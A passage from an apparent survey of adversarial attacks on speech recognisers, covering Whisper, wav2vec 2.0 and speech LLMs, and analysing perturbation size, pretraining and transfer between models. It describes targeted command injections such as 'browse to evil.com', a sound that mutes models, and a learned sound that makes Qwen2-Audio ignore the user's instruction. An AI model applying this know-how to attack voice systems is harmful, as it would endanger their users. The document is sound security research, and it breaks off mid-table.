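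Perturbation size varied among the chosen sentences by more than this gap. Under the CTC loss, 95% of the perturbations fell between −45 and −15 dB, a 32-fold range in amplitude. Some of that variation comes from the recordings and some from the target sentences, but Carlini and Wagner did not separate the two. The results also come from a 2018 recogniser with no large-scale pretraining, and they can't be carried over to Whisper, for which perturbation sizes were measured using different attacks.

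### Length relative to the recording

A longer target requires fitting more sounds into the same length of recording. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each extra character raised the perturbation by about 0.1 dB, so 20 more characters would add 2 dB, or about 26% in amplitude. A given target seemed easier to reach in longer recordings, although Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically. They suggest that a long recording already contains many of the needed sounds, so the attacker can silence the rest, while in a short recording the attacker has to create new sounds.

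Two experiments varied the amount of text per second. One, in *Dompteur* (2021), used 400 attacks with targets of 1 to 20 phones (individual speech sounds) per second of audio. The segmental SNR fell as the rate increased, then levelled off above 12 phones per second.

The other experiment comes from Miao, Chen and colleagues (2022). Their method, *FAAG*, saves computing time by altering only the start of a recording. They attacked DeepSpeech on 100 recordings, altering either the whole recording, as Carlini and Wagner had done, or only an opening stretch whose length they matched to the target.

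| Target | Characters | Distortion, whole recording | Distortion, opening only | Share of recording altered in the opening-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call john | 10 | 27 dB | 33 dB | 30% |
| call john smith | 15 | 29 dB | 35 dB | 46% |
| call john smith and david | 25 | 32 dB | 35 dB | 70% |

Higher values mean a louder perturbation here. These decibel values can't be compared with other papers', because Miao and colleagues' printed formula would give values near zero for any small perturbation, but the differences between them are still informative. When the attack can alter the whole recording, distortion rises with the length of the target. In the opening-only attack, the available time grows with the target, and distortion barely changes. Each phrase needs a louder perturbation when the attack has less time for it. In a separate test on ten recordings, shortening the altered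 stretch by one character's worth of time raised the distortion by about 5 dB.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the length of the target is not the deciding factor. Their figures are consistent with the number of characters per second mattering more than the total number of characters. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three phrases, all beginning with the same words.

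They define success as 1 minus the character error rate, which divides the number of wrong characters by the length of the target. When the attack covered the whole recording, the success rate was 84% for "call john" and 95% for the 25-character phrase. The output had on average 1.6 wrong characters for the shortest phrase and 1.1 for the longest, so most of the longer phrase's apparent advantage comes from its length.

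The effect of target length is clearer in extreme cases. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger, 2022) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack on English and German versions of DeepSpeech, with 40 pairs of recordings and targets per condition in each language. The attack always succeeded when the target was half as long as the original. When the target was meant to be 50% longer, the attack failed once in each language, both times on a target far longer than intended. In the English case, it had to turn "Poor Alice" into "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm", which has almost four times as many characters. If the recording lasted one second, DeepSpeech had 50 frames for a sentence that needs at least 40, counting one blank to separate the two o's in "door".

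### Distance in sound

A target that reuses the sounds of the recording should need less change than one that replaces them. Houdini's results suggest this, as does Carlini and Wagner's comparison of speech with classical music. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) tested perturbations that still work after playback through a loudspeaker. A pop song likewise needed a smaller perturbation than an instrumental piece by Bach, probably because the singer's voice already supplied speech sounds that could help form the target.

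These comparisons are indirect, because music differs from speech in other ways besides lacking words, and Houdini was a weaker attack. Miao and colleagues also infer that a larger phonetic gap requires louder noise, but they use this to explain irregular results and do not measure the gap.

In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied the target's sounds more systematically. Using one recording from each of 109 speakers, they tried to make DeepSpeech return each of 16 targets, from "yes" to long nonsense sentences that use almost every letter of the alphabet. Their main question was whether a speaker-recognition program would still identify the speaker after the attack. It always did for "yes" and "open the door". For one 108-character sentence, one of their two programs recognised the speaker only 44% of the time.

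They attribute part of the effect to fricatives, such as "s" and "sh", and affricates, such as "ch", which they found less stable than vowels. This is hard to separate from other influences in their examples. "Call emergency services" and "shhh she sees the sea fish" have similar lengths and both contain many fricatives, but the first changed the speaker's apparent identity considerably more, which is not the same as needing a larger perturbation.

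Dar and colleagues report SNRs from about 40 dB down to about 15 dB, with the lowest values for two targets of more than 100 characters. The perturbation's amplitude therefore ranged from about 1% to 18% of the speech's. The number of usable recordings fell from 109 for the short targets to 47 for one of the long ones, and they do not explain why. If the missing recordings were failures, the averages for long targets leave out the hardest cases. They also did not calculate how different each target sounded from the original sentence, so we can't tell from their results how many decibels a given phonetic distance adds.

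### Deleting, inserting and replacing a word

Many changes of meaning require only one word, such as adding or removing "not". In *TransAudio*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared three kinds of one-word edit. They computed each perturbation on a surrogate model and tested the altered recording on another open-source model, with the same maximum-norm budget for all three kinds. These are the results of their best version on 100 recordings in each language.

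| | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, success rate | 62% | 51% | 31% |
| English, SNR | 5.5 dB | 1.8 dB | 7.6 dB |
| Mandarin, success rate | 91% | 27% | 26% |
| Mandarin, SNR | 15.6 dB | 2.2 dB | −0.9 dB |

Qi and colleagues explain the order by the amount of information involved. An insertion has to add a word, and a substitution has to remove one as well. Part of the order also follows from how they counted successes. A deletion succeeded if the original word was missing from the output, whatever appeared in its place. A successful substitution would normally pass that test too, so the goals are again nested, here for a single word. The large difference in Mandarin suggests that the gap can be substantial, especially as the deletions also used much quieter perturbations.

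However, the perturbations were very loud. At −0.9 dB, the perturbation has slightly more energy than the speech. Insertions and substitutions also began from a synthetic recording of the new word, so a listener might hear some of it. The attack had to work on a model other than the surrogate, so the success rates depend on both how hard the edit is and how well the perturbation transfers. They therefore can't be used to calculate the smallest perturbation each edit needs.

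Still, the advantage of deletion is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding that silence is the easiest target. An attacker needs only to suppress sounds to change "do not open the valve" to "open the valve". The reverse change requires creating two words, so it can be harder even though both changes are equally serious for the user.

### Sentences the decoder finds improbable

The decoder also weighs how plausible the words are. DeepSpeech combines the output of its network with a separate model of word sequences, which in the English version comes from 220 million sentences. A simplified form of the score for a transcript y is

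score(y) = log P(y | x + δ) + λ · log P(y)

where P(y) is the probability of the words without the sound, and λ sets its weight. If a target is 1,000 times less probable than a competing transcript by the second term, the sound has to make up the difference. In token-by-token decoders, the first term already includes such preferences.

*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) has the most direct evidence. Its experiments placed the same sound before every recording given to LAS, a recogniser with a token-by-token decoder. The attack succeeded less often when the target was long or contained rare words, such as "carpe diem". The ten-word target "to be or not to be that is the question" succeeded on about 2% of recordings, and a much longer sentence about Sisyphus succeeded on none. Finding one sound that works for every speaker is harder than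 finding a perturbation for one recording, so these low rates are weak evidence about attacks on single recordings. The effect of rare words is also hard to isolate because the few phrases tested differ in other ways.

Context matters as well as vocabulary. When Miao and colleagues placed "call john smith" at the start of a recording, their attack worked about as well as one on the whole recording. At the end, the success rate stayed below 25%, and in the middle the attack did not work at all. They suspect that the recogniser's knowledge of language makes it harder to insert an unrelated phrase after ordinary speech. But they tested only one recording and one phrase, and the network's recurrent layers, which carry information from earlier sounds, could produce the same effect.

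A preference for plausible text can also help the attacker, because it makes gibberish improbable and may push a damaged transcript towards real words. When Cisse and colleagues tested altered recordings, their own recogniser, which used no language model, returned strings such as "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir", while Google Voice returned real words. Its transcript of "Her bearing was graceful and animated she led her son by the hand" began "Mary was grateful then admitted she let her son", which is coherent but false, although the rest made no sense. The attack had no target, so this new meaning was an accident. With a decoder that strongly favours real sentences, some replaced meaning could be easier to reach than gibberish, which would be consistent with the nested-goals argument.

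### A one-word edit and an unrelated sentence

Suppose an attacker has a two-second recording of "do not open the valve" and two possible targets with the same number of characters. "Do now open the valve" changes one letter, while "play some quiet music" differs from the original at 20 of its 21 positions. Both are exact-sentence goals and neither contains the other, so the nested-goals argument does not rank them. They differ in how many sounds have to change and in how the decoder scores the result.

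Suppose the attacker can turn "not" into "now" with a perturbation that lasts 0.2 seconds, and that the unrelated sentence needs the same amplitude for the whole two seconds. Both perturbations have the same maximum norm, so a researcher who reports only that norm would find no difference between them. But the Euclidean norm of the longer perturbation is √10 times as large, so the one-word edit has an SNR 10 dB higher.

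The assumption of equal amplitude is only for illustration. The unrelated sentence may need a higher amplitude because most of its sounds are missing from the recording. The one-word edit might work with a quieter perturbation spread over more than 0.2 seconds, since the network uses surrounding sound. "Do now open the valve" is also an unusual sentence, so getting the decoder to output it could take a larger perturbation than its sound would suggest.

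The search may also miss a smaller perturbation that would work. With the CTC loss, it wastes effort strengthening "do" and "open the valve", which were already right. Markert and colleagues point out this waste in a small experiment that changed single speech sounds, for example turning "can" into "con". Results from an attack with this loss could therefore understate the advantage of a one-word edit.

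They also ran the experiment closest to the comparison in this example. In one condition they inserted a single negation, and in another they used an unrelated sentence of about the same length. Both attacks succeeded in every case, in English and in German. But the attack could make the perturbation as loud as the target required, so equal success rates do not mean the perturbations were equally loud. They compared loudness only between the two languages, not between the negations and the unrelated sentences, so the difference in decibels is unknown even for DeepSpeech.

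There is less evidence for current models. The 2025 experiments by Dar and colleagues still used DeepSpeech. The tests on LAS and TransAudio's tests on newer networks did not minimise the perturbation for each recording. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper, but their exact-sentence result uses a fixed target, so it can't show how the perturbation varies with the target sentence. None of these studies compares one-word edits with unrelated sentences on Whisper, a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model or a recogniser with a large language model as its decoder. A direct measurement would keep the recordings, model, norm and search the same, change only the target, and report the SNR at which each kind of target reaches the same success rate.

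## Does large-scale pretraining make speech models harder to mislead?

Training on very large amounts of speech makes recognisers much more robust to random noise, but there is little evidence that it makes them harder to mislead with adversarial perturbations. Larger networks do make fewer errors under attack. In one small experiment, multilingual versions of Whisper also required perturbations 1.5 to 3.5 times as large as the English-only versions did to make them output one particular sentence.

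Large-scale pretraining could plausibly protect a speech model. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet, with many voices, microphones and background sounds, and might have learned to ignore small changes that do not affect the words. Its developers relied on this variety and did not add artificial noise during training. In 2022, Olivier and Raj tested whether the resulting robustness extends to computed perturbations. Their experiments are a useful baseline because they include attacks on nine versions of Whisper and, for comparison, on a Transformer trained only on the 960 hours of speech in LibriSpeech.

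### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

For the untargeted attacks, Olivier and Raj ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. Separately, they added white noise with the same energy as the speech (an SNR of 0 dB). The table shows the word error rate (WER) for the LibriSpeech-only model and four of the five multilingual versions of Whisper.

| Model | Parameters | Clean speech | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 35 dB | Attack, 40 dB |
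|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech only | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% |

Whisper large had a word error rate of 32.6% when white noise was as loud as the speech, but 45.3% under an adversarial perturbation with less than a fiftieth of the noise's amplitude. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, the perturbation had a hundredth of the noise's amplitude and still caused slightly more errors than the white noise.

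Whisper small and the LibriSpeech-only model are the best pair for judging the effect of training data, because they are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small made far fewer errors under white noise, but the two models were almost equal under attack. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training made it no more robust to untargeted attacks than a similar model trained on much less data. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a 2026 paper on attacks that use voice conversion, notes in its review of earlier work that robustness under natural conditions does not automatically carry over to attacks.

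Model size made more difference. At 35 dB, where the perturbation has 1.8% of the speech's amplitude, the WER fell from 103% for Whisper tiny to 45.3% for Whisper large, and the English-only versions showed a similar decline. The protection is still limited, since a WER of 45.3% is high for such a small perturbation. Olivier and Raj did not test an equally large model trained only on LibriSpeech, so we can't tell from their results whether size helps without the extra data.

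A model can tolerate loud noise and still fail under a quiet attack because an attacker can put the whole perturbation into a direction that causes an error, while random noise spreads over all the dimensions of the recording. Suppose a two-second recording has 32,000 samples, and the model makes an error once the recording has moved a certain distance in one particular direction. The typical component of random noise in that direction is only 1/√32,000, or about 1/179, of the noise's total size. The noise would have to be about 179 times as large as the attack, or 45 dB louder, to move the recording equally far in that direction. Real networks are more complicated and have many harmful directions, but the estimate is close to the factor of roughly 100 measured for Whisper large. Training on varied recordings can make a model tolerate typical noise without removing these directions.

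In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) compared random noise and attacks under the same budget on 1,000 recordings. With a maximum-norm bound of 0.005, noise raised the WER of Whisper base from 5.3% to 5.5%, while PGD raised it to 76.8%. The two perturbations scored similarly on automatic measures of sound quality, so lower overall sound quality does not explain the difference. Olivier and Raj had reported a WER of 102% for the same version of Whisper and the same numerical bound. But Prescott and colleagues first scaled every recording to the maximum possible peak, which made the speech louder relative to the perturbation, and they ran half as many steps.

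### Exact-sentence attacks on Whisper

Olivier and Raj also tried to make each model output "OK Google, browse to evil.com", using a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The next table shows their success rates as numbers of recordings and their average SNRs as perturbation amplitudes relative to the speech.

| Whisper version | English-only: successes | English-only: SNR (amplitude) | Multilingual: successes | Multilingual: SNR (amplitude) |
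|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB (0.9%) | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB (1.5%) |
| base | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB (1.2%) | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB (1.8%) |
| small | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB (1.0%) | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB (2.5%) |
| medium | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB (0.9%) | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB (3.3%) |
| large | no such version | | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB (4.7%) |

The LibriSpeech-only model produced the sentence on all 17 recordings, with perturbations averaging 37 dB below the speech, or 1.4% of its amplitude. Multilingual Whisper large needed perturbations 3.3 times as large as the LibriSpeech-only model did, and 3.2 times as large as multilingual Whisper tiny did. The English-only Whisper versions, trained on 438,000 hours of speech, needed perturbations about 30% smaller than the LibriSpeech-only model did. In this experiment, training on roughly 450 times as much English speech did not increase the size of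 the perturbation needed to produce the sentence.

The multilingual versions appear to support the claim better, but several features of the experiment make the size of their advantage uncertain.

With 17 recordings, the success rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 74% for nine successes, and from about 59% to 94% for fourteen. The averages may also cover different recordings for different models and leave out the hardest ones.

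All of the attacks used the same target sentence, which includes an unusual web address, so we can't tell from them whether multilingual models resist attacker-chosen sentences in general or only this one.

The attack also penalised loud perturbations, and the weight of this penalty was four times as high for small, medium and large as for tiny and base. The larger multilingual models needed louder perturbations, and the higher weight could have contributed to this or counteracted it. A higher weight favours quieter perturbations, but it also makes the target harder to reach, and the search tightened its bound only after reaching it. The weight was the same for small, medium and large, and across these three multilingual models the amplitude still rose by a factor of 1.9. It was also the same for English-only and multilingual versions of each size, and the multilingual version of medium needed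 3.5 times the amplitude of the English-only version.

Olivier and Raj write that they counted an attack as successful only if its SNR was above 30 dB. This is hard to reconcile with the average SNRs of 29.5 dB for multilingual medium and 26.6 dB for large, because values that all exceed 30 dB can't average less than that. They may not have applied the threshold to these models, or they may have included unsuccessful attacks in the averages. If they didn't apply it, some of the 14 successes for Whisper large would be failures under their definition.

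The search also limited how quiet the perturbations could get. It started with a bound that corresponded to an SNR of about 15 dB on average and multiplied the bound by 0.7 after each success, at most eight times. Each cut lowers the bound by 3.1 dB, so eight cuts lead to an SNR of about 40 dB if the perturbation is as large as the bound allows. (Olivier and Raj put the final SNR at up to 45 dB.) The English-only averages all lie between 38.7 and 41.3 dB, so they may partly reflect where the search stopped. Even quieter perturbations might have worked, in which case the English-only versions are less robust than the table suggests and the gap between them and the multilingual versions is wider.

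The firmest result is that the attack made each of the nine versions output the target sentence on more than half of the recordings, with average perturbation amplitudes below 5% of the speech. The multilingual versions' advantage against this attack is also fairly credible, because it appears at all four sizes in both the average SNR and the success rate. Its cause is unclear. Compared with the English-only versions, the multilingual ones had another 243,000 hours of training data, learned to translate as well as transcribe, and had to identify the language. Any of these differences could matter, or the search may have worked less well on the multilingual versions. Size alone doesn't explain the louder perturbations, since the English-only averages show no consistent trend from 39 million to 769 million parameters. Under untargeted attacks, the multilingual versions had no consistent advantage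 over the English-only ones.

### Comparing Whisper with wav2vec 2.0

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, whose pretraining needs no transcripts. It measured how many percentage points each of 114 kinds of disturbance, including PGD attacks at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB, added to the WER. Whisper large did best on average under random noise, echo and other ordinary disturbances, and the wav2vec 2.0 models did poorly. Under PGD, however, wav2vec 2.0 large had the smallest average increase among the main English models, 31.1 points, compared with 53.6 for Whisper large.

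This difference comes entirely from one of the two English test sets. The table shows the average increase in WER on each set and the amount of training speech Shah and colleagues list for each model.

| Model | Parameters | Training speech | Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million | 960 hours | 44.3 | 17.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 million | 60,000 hours | 58.0 | 24.0 |
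| wav2vec 2.0 large, "robust" version | 317 million | 63,000 hours | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 680,000 hours | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 680,000 hours | 43.6 | 63.6 |

On audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0 large and Whisper large were practically equal, although Whisper large is almost five times as big. Whisper small, which is closer in size to wav2vec 2.0 large, did much worse. At similar size, wav2vec 2.0 therefore had the advantage on both sets.

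Comparing the three wav2vec 2.0 models tests the effect of the amount of pretraining more directly, because they have the same number of parameters. The two with 60,000 hours or more did worse on audiobooks than the one with 960 hours, and no better on TED talks. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because one of the larger-data models also learned from machine-made transcripts and the other from more varied recordings. Still, it gives no sign that about 60 times as much pretraining speech makes a model harder to attack. Across all their models, Shah and colleagues found that the amount of training data had only a minor influence, while larger models tended to be more robust.

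The attacks raised wav2vec 2.0's WER on TED talks by only 18 points on average. This is surprisingly little, since the average includes a budget of 10 dB, at which the perturbation has almost a third of the speech's amplitude. The model was also less accurate on unaltered TED talks than on unaltered audiobooks, so there is no obvious reason for it to resist attacks better on TED talks. Shah and colleagues report the difference without explaining it. PGD may have searched less effectively on these recordings.

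The ranking also depends on the kind of attack. When Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation for all recordings, wav2vec 2.0 large became more vulnerable than Whisper large. Its WER on audiobooks rose by 29.0 points, compared with 3.4 for Whisper large.

Prescott and colleagues found an even larger advantage for wav2vec 2.0 under PGD. The attack raised the WER of Whisper base to 38.5% with a bound of 0.001, while wav2vec 2.0 base reached only 34.1% with a bound of 0.02, twenty times as large. Taken at face value, wav2vec 2.0 needed a perturbation 26 dB larger for similar damage, although the two models are close in size (95 million parameters, against 74 million for Whisper).

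Part of this difference probably comes from how errors spread. In Whisper, one wrong word affects all later ones, and the model can invent long passages. In a model that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), such as wav2vec 2.0, errors are more likely to stay local. Whisper can therefore have a higher WER because each error does more damage, even if the first error takes just as large a perturbation to cause. The uncertainty in Prescott and colleagues' averages fits this explanation. At a bound of 0.001, the 95% confidence interval was ±5.2 points for Whisper and ±0.7 for wav2vec 2.0, which would make sense if a few recordings produced very long wrong transcripts.

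CTC may also make PGD less effective. The attack raises the loss, which grows without limit as the probability of the correct transcript approaches zero. Since this probability is a sum of products over frames, a few frames with very low probabilities for the right characters can make the loss large even if most words are still correct. PGD may then keep pushing on those frames instead of spoiling other words. Shah and colleagues found that CTC models did better as a group, but a CTC version of Parakeet, an Nvidia recogniser with 1.1 billion parameters, still had an average increase of 71.2 points.

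*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that PGD understates how vulnerable wav2vec 2.0 is. The study used a large version of the model, pretrained on about 60,000 hours of speech, and LibriSpeech recordings to simulate an attack on live speech, in which the attacker hears only the opening seconds. A language model predicts the next words, and a second network, trained in advance, uses this prediction to generate a perturbation for the following three seconds. At 20 dB, the WER rose from 2.05% to 35.6%. In every setting without a delay, this attack did more damage than PGD, even though PGD had the complete recording and the correct transcript. An attacker with the whole recording could have used the same perturbation, so PGD had failed to find the best one available. The smaller increases that PGD caused in the other two studies may likewise be due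 as much to the limits of its search as to the robustness of the model.

### Training with noisy speech

If tolerance of noise and resistance to attacks had the same cause, adding noise to the training data should improve both. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four kinds of recogniser on 100 hours of LibriSpeech under three conditions. The first used unaltered recordings, the second included recordings played 5% faster or slower, and the third also added background noise and echo. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's exact-sentence attack on 300 recordings for each model.

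The table compares unaltered recordings with the full set of alterations. The decibel values are ratios of the speech's peak to the perturbation's peak, not SNRs, but a higher value again means a quieter perturbation.

| Model | Unaltered training | Training with noise, echo and speed changes | Change in amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder 1 | 27.2 dB | 23.9 dB | +46% |
| Encoder-decoder 2 | 42.0 dB | 37.7 dB | +65% |
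| Transformer | 56.3 dB | 54.9 dB | +17% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 35.4 dB | 35.4 dB | none |

For the two encoder-decoder models, the perturbations had to be 3 to 4 dB louder. The attack's success rate on the first model also fell from 88.3% to 74.0%. That model had become much more tolerant of ordinary noise too, with its WER on noisy speech dropping from 19.5% to 11.5%. These results show a modest connection between robustness to noise and robustness to the attack.

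Training with the full set of alterations did not make the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model harder to mislead. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that the model had already encountered noisy speech in pretraining, which would explain why its transcripts of noisy recordings hardly improved. Training with speed changes alone gave 29.6 dB, meaning that a perturbation needed almost twice the amplitude it needed after training on unaltered speech. Adding noise and echo removed this advantage. There is no obvious reason why, and with only one model per condition, the result may reflect chance differences between training runs.

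The choice of model mattered more than the noise. After unaltered training, the perturbations for one encoder-decoder model were 5.5 times as large as for the other, although the two differ mainly in their vocabulary of word pieces and their language model. The pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model falls between them, so pretraining does not explain the ranking. Neither does accuracy on clean speech, which showed no clear connection with the attack's success rate.

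### Language detection and the end of the text

Large multitask models make some decisions with a single token, which gives attackers more targets. Unless the user specifies the language, multilingual Whisper first chooses a language token, and every later word depends on that choice. Olivier and Raj attacked this step in Whisper medium, using 100 sentences in each of seven languages. With only 30 steps of PGD, they pushed the language detector towards English, Tagalog or Serbian using perturbations 45 dB below the speech, or about 0.6% of its amplitude.

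For Armenian and Lithuanian, which have little data in Whisper's training set, the WER rose above 100%. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the attack could raise the WER to 75% or more. The WER for English and Italian rose less, by 16 to 60 percentage points, when the detector chose another language. For languages with little training data, the outputs were mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true language and the false one, so the attack destroyed the meaning without replacing it.

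Olivier and Raj also computed one perturbation from 70 sentences and added it to new recordings in all seven languages. At almost 40 dB, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 points. An attacker could prepare such a perturbation in advance instead of computing a new one for each recording.

Multilingual training may therefore make it harder for an attacker to produce an exact sentence, while making it easy to destroy the meaning by fooling the language detector. An operator who knows the language can avoid this weakness by specifying the language, because the model then doesn't use the detector, and English-only versions don't have one.

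A token-by-token decoder also has to end its transcript, which it does by producing a special end-of-text token. If that token comes first, the transcript is empty. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, notes that a short learned sound played before the speech can make Whisper produce this token too early. An attacker needs only one wrong token at the start to mute a token-by-token model, but needs a blank in nearly every frame to mute a CTC model.

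Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, tried this on two systems in which a large language model produces the text. One was Qwen2-Audio, which reuses Whisper's encoder and might therefore inherit some of its weaknesses, and the other was Granite-Speech. They searched for a sound a that maximises

P(y₁ = end of text | a followed by x)

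over a collection of recordings x. The search used the models' gradients, but the finished sound works on recordings that were not part of the search. A sound of 0.64 seconds did not mute Qwen2-Audio at all, although Ma and colleagues report that one of this length had been enough for Whisper medium in earlier work. They attribute the difference to the size of the newer models. With 3.2 seconds, the attack muted 99.9% of recordings.

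Granite-Speech was harder to mute when it used beam search, which compares several possible transcripts before choosing one. With the same length of sound, the attack muted 98.5% of recordings when the model took the most likely token at each step, but only 46.0% with beam search. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the default beam-search settings, which favoured longer outputs. The decoding method can therefore greatly affect how easily a model is muted, even when the network and its training stay the same.

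The sound that muted Qwen2-Audio came from English audiobooks, but it also muted at least 96.7% of recordings from three other English collections. In other languages, it muted between 74.0% of recordings (German) and 98.4% (Chinese). Other sounds were selective, including one that muted 85.4% of English recordings and none of the French ones.

Ma and colleagues also used a learned sound to make Qwen2-Audio ignore the user's instruction. When asked to translate English speech into French, the model transcribed the English instead. The average probability that the output was French, according to a language-detection program, fell from 80.8% to 0.2%. The attack preserved the speaker's meaning, as the English output had a WER of 6.3%, close to the 5.2% that the model achieved when asked to transcribe.

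These attacks don't fit the scale used to measure perturbations added to speech. The attack sound comes before the speech and leaves the words untouched, so its success depends on its length as well as its loudness, and Ma and colleagues don't report an SNR. A listener might understand every word and still notice more than three seconds of strange sound beforehand.

### Results on newer models

The claim most needs testing on recent recognisers, but a brief literature search found no white-box exact-sentence attack with a stated SNR and success rate on one released in 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Prescott and colleagues (2026) and Xie and colleagues (2026) ran untargeted attacks on older models. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes an exact-sentence attack, but on an older recogniser and with a perturbation that has to survive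 playback through a loudspeaker.

One of the closest results comes from *Decoding Deception* (G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025). The researchers, who work at a Bosch company that sells AI security products, attacked Distil-Whisper, a compressed version of Whisper Large v3. They give five examples of targeted attacks, at 15 to 31 dB, but no success rate. Three of the attacks change only a word or so. One of these changes "Okay google, call 911" to "call 999" at 31 dB, and another changes "open Youtube" to "uninstall Youtube" at 22 dB. The other two attacks replace literary sentences with unrelated commands at 15 and 18 dB. This fits the idea that small edits can be made with quieter perturbations than unrelated sentences can, but five selected examples can't establish it.

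Distil-Whisper looked very robust in G and colleagues' untargeted tests, where its WER rose only from 2.1% to 3.8% at about 25 dB. But their attack took a single step along the gradient, while Olivier and Raj used 200 steps and raised the WER of the original Whisper large to 45.3% at 35 dB. G and colleagues also altered the spectrogram instead of the waveform for this test, so their decibel values may not describe how loud a perturbation of the recording would be. The difference in results more likely comes from the attack than from an improvement in the model.

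## What do models built on the same pretrained encoder inherit?

Developers often build a recogniser by fine-tuning a published encoder on their own data. They may keep the finished model secret, but anyone can download the encoder and use it, or another recogniser built on it, as a surrogate. If the encoder's weaknesses remain after fine-tuning, a perturbation computed on the surrogate may also mislead the secret model.

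When a perturbation makes one self-supervised model output a chosen sentence, related models often output much of the same sentence, while recognisers without self-supervised pretraining output almost none of it. Perturbations that only cause transcription errors transfer more widely, even between models that share no pretraining.

### How a weakness can survive fine-tuning

A recogniser can be written as g(h(x)), where the encoder h turns the sound into vectors and g turns the vectors into text. Suppose two companies use the same h without changing it, and each trains its own g. A perturbation that moves the vectors from h(x) to h(x + δ) then sends the same altered vectors to both output stages. For a small perturbation, the change is roughly

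h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ J(x) δ

The matrix J(x) describes how much each number in the representation changes in response to each sample of the recording. Some directions of δ hardly move the vectors, while others move them a lot. These sensitive directions depend only on h, so both recognisers share them.

The two recognisers can still return different text. A large shift of the vectors will probably spoil both transcripts, which is enough for an untargeted attack. A targeted attack has to shift the vectors so that both output stages produce the chosen sentence, which is less likely because the stages were trained separately.

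Fine-tuning usually also changes part of h, such as the Transformer layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The sensitive directions may change little because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, but this has to be tested.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) ran such a test in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They used four recognisers with the same encoder, the base version of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Each was fine-tuned on a different amount of transcribed speech, from 1 to 960 hours. They computed exact-sentence perturbations on each recogniser in turn (the surrogate), at an SNR of about 30 dB, and tested the altered recordings on the others. Their score is 1 minus the WER against the target sentence, or 0 if that is negative, so 50% means that about half of the target's words were right. The numbers in brackets are for the surrogate itself.

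| Attacked recogniser | Surrogate fine-tuned on 960 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, 960 hours | (85%) | 49% | 31% | 18% |
| Same encoder, 100 hours | 54% | (98%) | 48% | 25% |
| Same encoder, 10 hours | 43% | 60% | (98%) | 30% |
| Same encoder, 1 hour | 34% | 44% | 45% | (99%) |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, pretrained on the same speech | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
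| Six other pretrained models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two models without pretraining | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The 43% may be a misprint, because the paper gives the identical figure for the share of correct characters.)

When two models shared a pretrained encoder but were fine-tuned differently, a perturbation made for one still produced between 18% and 60% of its target on the other, but almost none of it when the encoders differed. Olivier and colleagues do not count the same-encoder results as transfer, since the models share a pretrained representation. However, an attacker who knows which published encoder a secret model was built on would be in this position.

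### Transfer between separately pretrained encoders

A stronger attack also worked on models whose encoders had been pretrained separately. In earlier tests on DeepSpeech2, a successor to DeepSpeech, perturbations that made one network output an exact target sentence did not do so on another, even when both were trained with the same settings. Olivier and colleagues made three main changes to the usual search. They minimised the summed loss of two surrogates, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogates at each step, so that the perturbation could not rely on details of one network. Finally, they kept the version that worked best on a third model, the base version of Data2Vec.

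They attacked 85 recordings of 3 to 7 seconds and gave each one a target of similar length, taken from other LibriSpeech recordings. They then tested the altered recordings on 12 models that they had not used in the search. The table shows 11 of them. The twelfth, another version of wav2vec 2.0 base, gave results similar to those of the version shown.

| Attacked model | Self-supervised pretraining | Target score, 30 dB | Target score, 22 dB | WER against the spoken words, 30 dB |
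|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT extra-large | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 80.9% | 95.5% | 100% |
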